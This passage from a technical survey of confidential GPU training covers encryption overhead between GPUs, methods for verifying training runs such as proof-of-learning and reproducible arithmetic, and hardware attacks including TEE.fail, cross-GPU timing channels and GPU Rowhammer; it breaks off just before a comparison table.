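Training launches more kernels per step than this program does, but each one usually does far more work. If a step launches 5,000 kernels and each launch takes an extra 12 microseconds, the added time is 0.06 seconds, which is 12% of a half-second step but less than 0.5% of a 14-second step.

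Larger batches also reduce the overhead. Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers on an H100 with the small images in CIFAR-100. With 64 images per batch, encrypted training took 31% longer than unencrypted training on average, and up to 53% longer. With 1,024 images per batch, the average overhead fell to 6.7%.

### Adding up gradients in a ring

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data at every step. In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the weights and trains on different examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. This operation is called an all-reduce, and it usually passes pieces of the gradients around a ring.

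Suppose three GPUs have each computed a gradient with three numbers. In each of four rounds, GPU 0 sends one number to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends one to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends one to GPU 0. In the first two rounds, the receiver adds the number to its own, and in the last two it replaces its own number with a finished total.

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
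| After round 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After round 2 | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After round 3 | 12, 15, 12 | 5, 15, 18 | 12, 13, 18 |
| After round 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

In round 1, for example, GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds it to its 4 and gets 5. In round 2, GPU 1 sends the 5 to GPU 2, which adds it to its 7. GPU 2 now has the total, 12, which reaches the other GPUs in the last two rounds.

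Encrypting the link adds work for both the sender and the receiver in every round. In the first two rounds, a GPU has to decrypt the number it receives, add its own and encrypt the sum before sending it on. In the last two rounds the numbers do not change, but each pair of neighbours has its own key, so a GPU passing a number on must still decrypt it and encrypt it again.

Each GPU therefore encrypts once and decrypts once per round. With n GPUs there are 2(n − 1) rounds, so each GPU performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations. That is 8 operations for three GPUs, 12 for four and 28 for eight.

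The amount of data grows more slowly, because adding GPUs splits the gradients into smaller pieces. With two GPUs, each sends as many bytes as the whole gradient contains; with four, each sends 1.5 times as many, and with eight, 1.75 times. Encryption overhead therefore grows much more as GPUs are added if it is fixed per message than if it is proportional to the number of bytes.

### A 41-fold slowdown and a 13% slowdown

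In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that encryption made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, but Asad and Grunseid found a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight GPUs.

| | Lee and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | University of Southern California | Confidential.ai, a vendor |
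| Encryption between GPUs | Imitated with ordinary GPU kernels | NVIDIA's own, on eight B200s |
| How the GPUs share the work | Each trains a full copy of the model | Each holds part of the model |
| Models | ResNet, BERT and GPT-2 | Two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion weights |
| Slowdown | 8.68 times on average and 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL, on four GPUs | 11 to 13% with 16-bit numbers, 24% with 8-bit |

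In the 2025 study, Lee and colleagues wrote their own kernels to encrypt, decrypt and check the data in place of hardware link encryption, because NVIDIA had not released a driver that let one confidential virtual machine use several GPUs. They compared this imitation with a real H100 on single-GPU training, and it came within 16% for the ResNets and about 1.3% for the language models. Single-GPU training sends no data between GPUs, so the comparison did not test how realistic the encrypted links were.

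The simulated encryption appears to have added a large fixed overhead to each message. In one test, the overhead was only 8% higher for a message 2.8 times as large. Total overhead also tripled from two GPUs to four, as did the number of operations, while the number of bytes grew by only half.

Blackwell's built-in encryption circuits slow communication far less. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that large transfers lost 11 to 18% of their speed. All-reduce fell from 185 GB per second to 156, a drop of 16%, although they list it as 10% in their table. The time for a short message rose from 3.7 microseconds to 14.5.

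In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-2-XL ran 142 all-reduces per training step. On four GPUs, each all-reduce has six rounds, so each GPU sends 852 messages per step. An extra 11 microseconds per message adds up to about 9 milliseconds per step. The extra time per byte is on top of that, but it cannot produce a slowdown close to 41-fold.

The choice of workload also made the 2025 figures worse. GPT-2-XL filled the GPU's memory, so each GPU trained on one example at a time. The GPUs did very little arithmetic per step but still exchanged about 6 GB of gradients for all 1.5 billion weights. A larger batch would have spread the same exchange over more computation.

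Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown by sending fewer, larger messages. PyTorch collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. Small buckets normally help because GPUs can exchange early gradients while still computing later ones, but when encryption is slow, the number of messages matters more than this overlap.

Raising the average bucket from 44 MB to 430 MB cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the total encryption overhead by 90%. GPT-2-XL was then 3.03 times slower than without protection on four GPUs and 1.62 times slower on two. Doubling the bucket size again made performance worse, because the imitation could no longer check all the pieces of a message at once. Nine transfers looks too low, since nine buckets of 430 MB hold only 3.9 GB, while the original 145 held about 6.4 GB, but the improvement in running time does not depend on that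 count.

Other ways of dividing the work added much less running time, even with the imitated encryption. When Lee and colleagues split the weights and gradients between two GPUs, so that neither held the whole model, running time rose by 21%.

Their results show how much encrypted links would slow training on GPUs without such circuits, including Hopper. With eight GPUs, the imitation made training 16 times slower on average and 81.8 times slower for GPT-2-XL.

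### How solid the 10 to 13% is

Asad and Grunseid's 2026 result comes from real hardware, with each job run with and without protection on the same server and disk. A step of the 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without. A step of the other model, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only a few parts of the network, took 2.40 seconds with protection and 2.16 without.

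Neither run tested the gradient exchange that Lee and colleagues studied. The 41-billion-weight run split each layer's matrices across all eight GPUs, so the all-reduce combined intermediate values. In the other run, the GPUs mostly exchanged data going to and from the experts.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs but publish no breakdown. If encryption slows an all-reduce by 16%, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of each step waiting for data for the total slowdown to reach 13%. That is possible, though launch overhead and the delay on short messages may also have contributed.

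The 24% figure for 8-bit numbers is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But even without protection, their 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than their 16-bit step. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

Verma and Drean measured higher overhead on similar hardware. They fine-tuned two language models, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. They report the overhead as a drop in throughput, which the last column converts to extra time per step.

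| GPUs | Model | Method | Throughput lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B | All weights | 18.0% | 22% |
| 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B | All weights | 21.0% | 27% |
| 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

LoRA suffers more because it does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same launching and coordination.

Training on the H200, a Hopper GPU, slowed down about as much as on Blackwell, even though Hopper's NVLink traffic is in plaintext. The two platforms ran different models, so the comparison is not clean, but Verma and Drean also timed the exchanges directly and found a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds per short message on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Most of the fixed delay therefore comes from something other than link encryption, possibly setup work in NVIDIA's firmware.

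Verma and Drean based each figure on one run with protection and one without, so small differences mean little. Both groups that reported Blackwell results have a commercial interest in low numbers, but their figures still differ by a factor of two or more. Software probably contributes to the gap, since Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, a library that NVIDIA tuned for large-scale training, while Verma and Drean used a more general one. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a throughput loss of 1.0 to 7.5% for text generation on eight B300s.

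### No measurement across machines

Each of these studies used a single server with at most eight GPUs. Developers train the largest language models on thousands of GPUs across many machines, where the overhead of confidential training could be highest.

The confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so gradients bound for another server pass through the CPUs at both ends. Both transfers between CPU and GPU use the slow encrypted path. Lee and colleagues expected the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but did not test this.

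Suppose many eight-GPU servers train a model with 70 billion weights by data parallelism. The gradients take up 140 GB at two bytes each, or 17.5 GB per GPU if the eight GPUs in a server divide them equally. In a ring of many servers, each GPU sends nearly twice its share, about 35 GB. At 10 GB per second this takes roughly 3.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.7 seconds over a 400-gigabit network card. The virtual machine also has to encrypt the data again for the network, and incoming gradients may compete for the same CPU core.

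Training software could overlap some of that time with computation or exchange gradients less often, but training that splits one model across servers would send data several times per step and could slow down more. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP's direct encrypted connections to remove the detour once both the GPU and the network card support them, but their server did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

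## Verifying a training run, 2021 to 2026

Attestation lets a customer check which software a machine loaded before training began, but not what happened afterwards. The training program may have read altered files, an attacker may have exploited a bug to redirect a kernel partway through the run, or a faulty chip may have made arithmetic errors. A regulator or a buyer of the finished model also needs to know which data it was trained on, but an ordinary attestation report does not cover that.

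One remedy is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. GINN's enclave did this during the run. From 2021, other researchers tried to do it after the run, without a TEE.

### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log. The trainer saves the weights every few steps and records, for every step, the settings, which examples were in the batch, and a hash of those examples. A verifier can later load one checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next one, and accept the log if the resulting weights are within a set tolerance of the logged weights.

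Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier checks only the few largest updates in each pass through the data. Honest training changes the weights in small steps, and Jia and colleagues expected that a forger who skipped work would leave a large jump somewhere.

Tests of the scheme on two image classifiers measured error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks. For the smaller network, repeating a single step gave weights within 0.1% of that distance from the logged ones. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave weights 96% of that distance away. The verifier therefore has to restart from logged checkpoints, and the trainer has to store them. One checkpoint per pass through the data kept the error well below that of a full rerun, but a run of 200 passes then requires storing 200 copies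 of the weights.

The verifier also has to see the training examples used in the steps it repeats. The trainer can publish only hashes at first and reveal examples on request, but this gives the data little protection. Each pass through the data set in the tests had 390 steps. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier that repeated one step per pass would see about 40% of the data set by the end of training, and one that repeated five would see 92%.

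### Forging a log

The first published attack came the same year, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A forger who has a finished network but no training history invents checkpoints between some starting weights and the finished ones, then alters training images until they produce almost no gradient. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the checkpoints were. A verifier could stop it by requiring closer checkpoints and a tighter tolerance.

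They then found an attack that needs less computation and that a tighter tolerance does not stop. Suppose the tolerance is 0.008. The forger logs two checkpoints 0.003 apart and claims a learning rate so small that training barely changes the weights. The verifier repeats the steps from the first checkpoint, ends up almost where it started, and measures a difference of about 0.003 from the second, so the forged update passes. Inventing an update this way requires no training and takes about one arithmetic operation per weight, and the log can name any training examples. The attack worked even when the verifier checked every update. A dishonest trainer could presumably use the same method to give a network with a backdoor an innocent-looking training log.

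Checking only the largest updates created another weakness. If the verifier recomputes the five largest in each pass through the data, a forger can use a high learning rate to make five genuine updates the largest and invent the rest.

Fang and colleagues showed that a tolerance scaled to the size of each update rejected all the attacks known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, because nobody has a good enough theory of how much honest reruns should differ.

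A cryptographic proof of training would not have to allow for small numerical differences between runs and could keep the data secret, but producing one takes far too long. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. The paper's own method, which repeats the step exactly, took 6 seconds on a comparable task.

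### Why two GPUs disagree

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently, so their results can differ. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list further causes in *OPEN-1B*. Some chips round once when they compute a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace the very smallest numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different makers' random number generators produce different sequences from the same seed.

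Machine-learning libraries offer a deterministic mode, but it only makes a program repeatable on the same kind of machine, so an auditor with a different GPU still gets different weights.

### Logging the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer, which removes most differences between GPUs. A few remain because the two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the trainer and auditor rounded to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3.

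The trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But if the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, and copying the trainer's "down" would make the auditor round 1.9999 to 1. The trainer avoids this by logging a direction only for values near a rounding boundary, such as 1.5, and "ignore" for the rest.

With this log, three different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical weights, both when training ResNet-50 on small images and when fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The log for ResNet-50 took up at least 91 MB per step, or about 7 terabytes over the run of some 78,000 steps. The auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step, out of some 456 million logged values.

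The auditor repeats the whole run and hashes its checkpoints into a tree, where each node is the hash of the two below it. If the top hash matches the trainer's, every checkpoint matches. If the top hashes differ, the two parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

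A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such a trainer could choose only among models that differ in a few rounding decisions, too few to plant a particular backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to later work. The argument holds only if the auditor ignores the log for values that are not near a rounding boundary. The client also needs at least one honest auditor, and that auditor sees the data and the weights.

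### Two trainers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) lets the client hire two or more trainers for the same job. The client can act as the referee even if it could not train the model itself.

1. Each trainer sends a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each trainer sends hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge.
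3. The trainers rerun that interval with closer checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single training step.
4. They send hashes covering the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. If they disagree about an input, the earlier hashes settle it. If they disagree about the output, the referee runs that one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

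When trainers return different models, a referee settles the dispute by running a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints per round, the reruns needed to find that operation add less than 6% to the training work. An honest trainer always wins the dispute, but if all the trainers collude, they can return the same wrong model and no dispute arises.

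Verde avoids rounding logs by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Its library, RepOps, computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms within each entry one by one, in the same order on every GPU. Training a version of Llama with about a billion weights took 67% longer than with NVIDIA's standard routines on an A100, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Two trainers running this job on A100s would thus use about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Small models slowed down more, and training DistilBERT took about four times as long even on the A100. These tests used 32-bit numbers, but large models usually train with 16-bit ones, which are faster.

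The first version of RepOps supported only one GPU per trainer. Its developer, Gensyn, later extended it to clusters and used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order in which GPUs add up their gradients and made the sequence of training text independent of the number of GPUs. An auditor can replay any step on one NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple computer, and the result should match the original to the last bit.

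Nobody could replay the whole run on such a machine, so many auditors each certify a few steps. Together they need to cover every step, because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. If auditors picked steps at random and made as many checks as there were steps, about 37% of the steps would still go unchecked. The scheme also depends on publishing the data, code and checkpoints, so it suits open models but not models trained on private data such as hospital records.

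The performance penalty for exactly reproducible arithmetic is shrinking. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that kernels with a fixed order of operations reduce matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%, and cites DeepSeek-V4 as a leading model whose training software is deterministic from end to end. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a method that leaves the trainer's kernels unchanged and reproduces the rounding of NVIDIA's matrix units on a CPU, so the checker only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. The method matched every result in tests on matrices 4,096 entries wide. A complete checker would also have to reproduce the other operations in a training step.

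### Certifying a model without showing the data

Customers who need confidentiality cannot hand their data to an auditor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a TEE to certify statements such as "this model is the result of fine-tuning that model on this data set".

PAL\*M runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 in confidential mode. It hashes the data set, the starting model and the settings as it loads them, trains the model, and hashes the result. It then adds the hashes, the name of the operation and the GPU's attestation to the virtual machine's signed attestation report. A regulator checks the report and compares the data set's hash with a reference value from a trusted authority, without seeing the data or the weights.

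Large data sets stay on the host's disk, where the operator could give PAL\*M one version for hashing and another for training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it uses it. Training reads the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would depend on that order, so PAL\*M converts each record's hash to a large number and multiplies these numbers together modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order. Each hash also covers the record's position in the data set, so the product changes if the host supplies record 7 when PAL\*M requests record 12.

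Hashing a record this way takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the job. Training GPT-2 took about 43 milliseconds per record, so hashing lengthened the full run from 401 minutes to 425. With the data set in protected memory, where one ordinary hash is enough, the difference was negligible. Fine-tuning three models with 4 to 8 billion weights took 1.4 to 2.1% longer with the data on disk. Simple data processing slowed the most, because it does so little work per record. Computing word statistics for a large collection of books took 74% longer, although Chantasantitam and colleagues report this as 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the new total. The baseline runs for all these figures also used TDX and the H100's confidential mode.

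PAL\*M assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware is sound, and its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. It does not recheck the arithmetic, so a faulty GPU would produce a wrong model with a valid certificate. The prototype used one GPU, and certifying training across several machines is still an open problem.

### Watching kernels while they run

A kernel with a correct hash can still run incorrectly if it has a bug. In one known attack, oversized input overflows an array in GPU memory and overwrites the kernel's return address, so the GPU jumps to code the attacker chose.

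*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this attack and detected it. WarpGuard records the path that each group of 32 threads takes through a kernel and compares it with the paths the program allows. It also checks that the CPU launched the right kernel with the right settings. The team tested it on a small embedded board with inference and benchmark programs, but not with training. Its security relies on the operating system and the driver being uncompromised, so a cloud customer would have to run both inside a confidential virtual machine.

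ShadowScope (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a program's performance counters, such as the number of instructions and memory reads, with those recorded during trusted runs. It detected up to 100% of attacks under controlled conditions, and a proposed hardware version slowed programs by 4.6% on average. Its threat model covers attacks by another user of the GPU, not by the operator. The software version also conflicts with NVIDIA's confidential mode, which turns the counters off. ShadowScope is also unlikely to detect doctored training data, because a matrix multiplication executes much the same instructions whatever values it multiplies.

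### What each approach detects, costs and assumes

| | What it detects | Cost | Whom or what the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Large departures from the log, but known attacks evade it | Many stored checkpoints and partial reruns | A verifier who sees the data |
| Rounding logs | Any change to the final weights beyond the logged rounding | A second full run, with both runs slower, and terabytes of logs | One honest auditor who sees the data and weights |
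| Verde | Any difference between the trainers' results | At least two full runs, each slower than normal | One honest trainer; all trainers see the data |
| PAL\*M | The wrong data, settings or software | Up to about 6% in training | Intel, NVIDIA and the hardware's physical security |
| WarpGuard | Hijacked or substituted kernels | Moderate slowdown | The operating system, driver and CUDA |
| ShadowScope | Kernels that behave unusually | 4.6% with new hardware | The GPU's performance counters |

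Recomputation and attestation fail for different reasons. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge a PAL\*M certificate but cannot make an honest rerun agree with a false model. Colluding trainers can defeat Verde without compromising any hardware. A customer could combine the two methods by having a second provider replay the run inside its own confidential virtual machine, which would hide the data from both operators. This would cost at least twice as much as training once, plus the overhead of exact arithmetic and confidential computing.

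## Attacks and remaining trust, 2025 to 2026

Attestation depends on outsiders being unable to extract signing keys from the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered such keys from up-to-date Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe how they then ran AI programs outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. Other teams have since used timing to leak information between GPUs and have flipped bits in GPU memory, but none has shown either attack on a GPU in confidential mode.

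### Equal data, equal ciphertext

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attacker places a device called an interposer between the CPU and a memory module and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and read the signals with outdated test instruments.

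The recorded traffic is ciphertext because TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. AES-GCM avoids this on the PCIe link by using a new counter value for every message. Early SGX used similar counters for memory, but Intel dropped them from its server chips.

Suppose a program writes a secret to one address, one bit at a time, and the attacker records the ciphertexts 7C, 7C, A3 and 7C. The attacker cannot decrypt them but can see that the third bit differs from the others. An attacker who also knows that the first bit is 0 can infer that the secret is 0, 0, 1, 0.

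Signing a report produces a similar pattern. The signing program uses a secret number to pick entries from a table that anyone can compute. The team needed to observe only one signature to match ciphertexts to entries, work out the secret number, and derive the signing key from it.

Programmers often protect such code by making it constant-time, so that its running time and the addresses it uses don't depend on the secret. This doesn't stop TEE.fail, because the values in memory still depend on the secret. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The Ciphertext Hiding feature in these processors stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the memory traffic directly.

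### What a stolen key allows

On an Intel server, one enclave certifies the keys that sign the machine's SGX and TDX reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that enclave's key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which indicates to customers that its protections are current. They could then use the key on any computer to sign a report containing any measurements they chose.

A training customer's server would accept such a report and send the disk key to a program on an ordinary computer. The operator could then read the data set and weights and alter the training. A PAL\*M certificate would be equally easy to forge.

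Better protection for Intel's signing enclave would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain that promises confidential transactions, and used it to obtain the network's master key. An interposer might also expose the GPU session keys, which the virtual machine holds in memory during confidential training. The training data would probably be harder to read, because text and images don't follow a predictable calculation that an attacker can match against a table.

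### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

The attack worked because nothing in the check tied the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. To know that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work, the customer has to rely on software in the virtual machine, which is supposed to query its own GPU and pass on the answer. The customer verifies that software through the CPU's report. For this reason, *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential jobs under Kubernetes, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor".

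An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can pass the nonce to any genuine GPU and return its response. The team demonstrated this with dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. A Jupyter server for running code interactively and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. Neither was a training job, but training customers perform the same check before sending data.

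Binding the GPU's report to a virtual machine would stop an attacker from borrowing a report, but an attacker with a forged CPU report could still connect a real GPU to an unprotected program and read each batch before encrypting it for the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation also establishes the GPU's identity and firmware but not its location, so the customer can't use it to tell where the GPU is (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026).

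### Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both targeted SGX on Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used recorded ciphertext to recover an SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of its equipment below $1,000 as well. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer to make two addresses lead to the same memory, which gave the attacker read and write access to enclaves.

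Intel responded that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such attacks, and pointed to its 2021 paper on server SGX, where it had said so. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It noted that an optional integrity mode on newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter where data goes. The mode would not obviously stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only need to read the traffic.

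Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on 28 October. The same day, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. The Hacker News reported both companies' replies but none from NVIDIA. NVIDIA had already said that its confidential mode does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks", though an attack using second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000 is hard to call sophisticated.

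The vendors fairly point out that they documented this limit before the attacks. Data centres also control who can reach their machines, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. A customer worried about remote intruders or an administrator who never enters the machine room still gets the protection the vendors promised.

Many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud operator, but the operator has physical access to the hardware. It also controls the operating system, as the attack requires, and can take as long as it likes. A rogue employee may not need long. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes and costs $1,000. It argues that the whole guarantee depends on the data centre keeping people,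 including insiders, away from the hardware.

Even customers of an honest, well-guarded cloud are not entirely safe from TEE.fail. An attacker who manages to redirect a customer's connection to a fake machine could use a key stolen from a server elsewhere to pass the usual checks. The customer therefore needs to confirm that the attestation report comes from a machine in the cloud it is paying for. Intel suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking a machine's location or accepting only listed CPUs, and several blockchain projects are adopting these measures.

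Such lists keep out impostors, but the customer must still trust the company that owns the machines on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in current processors. A complete fix will require new hardware that doesn't repeat ciphertext and can still protect a server's large memory. Software countermeasures are possible, but the researchers expect them to add a lot of overhead.

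### Timing leaks between tenants

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing channel that doesn't need the performance counters that NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off. The attacker and the victim rent separate GPUs in the same server. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in the host's memory and times the reads with the GPU's clock. When the victim's GPU writes a lot of data to the host, the reads slow down because both GPUs use the same memory controller.

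The signal depends mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim writes to. At a steady 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large region slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes that reused a small region had almost no effect. Song and colleagues attribute this to the IOMMU, the hardware that translates addresses for devices, because it has to look up each new page in tables that are also in host memory. The signal disappeared when they turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

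When the victim was a language model that kept part of its data in host memory, the attacker could estimate the length of each answer. The estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when the attacker could separate consecutive requests, as in six of nine trials on the larger models. The attacker could sometimes also detect refusals, because some models keep them short. This was 95.5% accurate for one small model but did not work for another that answered at full length.

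Song and colleagues tested RTX 6000 Ada cards and Blackwell workstation and server cards. They separated tenants by process, container or user account, and did not test confidential virtual machines or NVIDIA's confidential mode.

The leak would probably be weaker in confidential mode, where transfers go through a staging buffer. In the tests, ordinary transfers through a similar buffer gave no signal. The channel also responds mainly to data leaving the GPU, whereas training mostly sends batches the other way. However, Song and colleagues list large checkpoint writes among the exposed workloads, so another tenant might learn when a job saves its weights and how long that takes, but not what the weights are. The team found no measurable leak below about 2 GB per second.

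A cloud provider can close the channel by putting customers who don't trust one another on different memory controllers. In one test this cut the effect on the attacker's read times from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. This separation would not hide anything from the provider, which can watch the transfers directly.

A second channel affects tenants who share one GPU. *PAGE404* tested NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip, which can divide its GPU into partitions for different customers. The partitions share the counters that determine when memory pages move from the CPU to the GPU. Two cooperating programs in separate partitions used these counters to exchange about 8,500 bits per second, and a spy program estimated the length of a language model's text with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse. The test did not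 involve confidential mode either.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Reading a row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to write. Researchers had exploited Rowhammer on CPUs for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) showed it on a GPU, NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack corrupted the weights of another program's neural network, making it less accurate.

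Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used the same effect to take control of the whole GPU. They flipped bits in the page tables so that an ordinary program could read and write any GPU memory. The program leaked a language model's weights, and by changing one instruction in a matrix library, it cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. It also gained full control of the host computer, because the driver on the CPU trusted data from the GPU.

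GPUBreach works only if error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. NVIDIA recommends turning it on to prevent Rowhammer attacks, but it slows a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

ECC was a weak defence on these cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered some rows much harder than others and flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error ended every program on the GPU, which then needed a reset. The team estimates that such an attack would make a cloud GPU unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. They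 also found a triple error that ECC silently miscorrected, and used it to take over the host.

GPUThor flipped bits on only four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all of which use GDDR6 memory and predate NVIDIA's confidential mode. It found no flips on newer GDDR6 cards, cards with GDDR6X, or the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2 memory, which is stacked inside the GPU's package. It reports no tests on the H100 or any Blackwell GPU.

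Data-centre GPUs may not be immune. *GPUHammer* cites tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU in which activating a row about 20,000 times was enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. The same paper marks the effect of confidential mode on its attack as unknown.

Confidential mode would make such an attack harder for another customer to carry out, because the confidential virtual machine normally has its GPUs to itself. The attack is more likely to come from code in the customer's own job, such as a tampered software package. That code could change weights during training without affecting the attestation report. Recomputing the affected steps on another machine, as Verde does in a dispute, would expose the change.

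### Which attackers each design covers

The table compares the main designs against five attackers. A curious administrator reads whatever the host software can reach but changes nothing. A compromised hypervisor can also tamper with the job, and none of the designs prevents it from stopping the job. Another tenant runs programs on the same hardware, and a person with a probe can attach equipment to the server. The chip vendor makes the CPU or GPU and might build in a flaw or misuse its keys.

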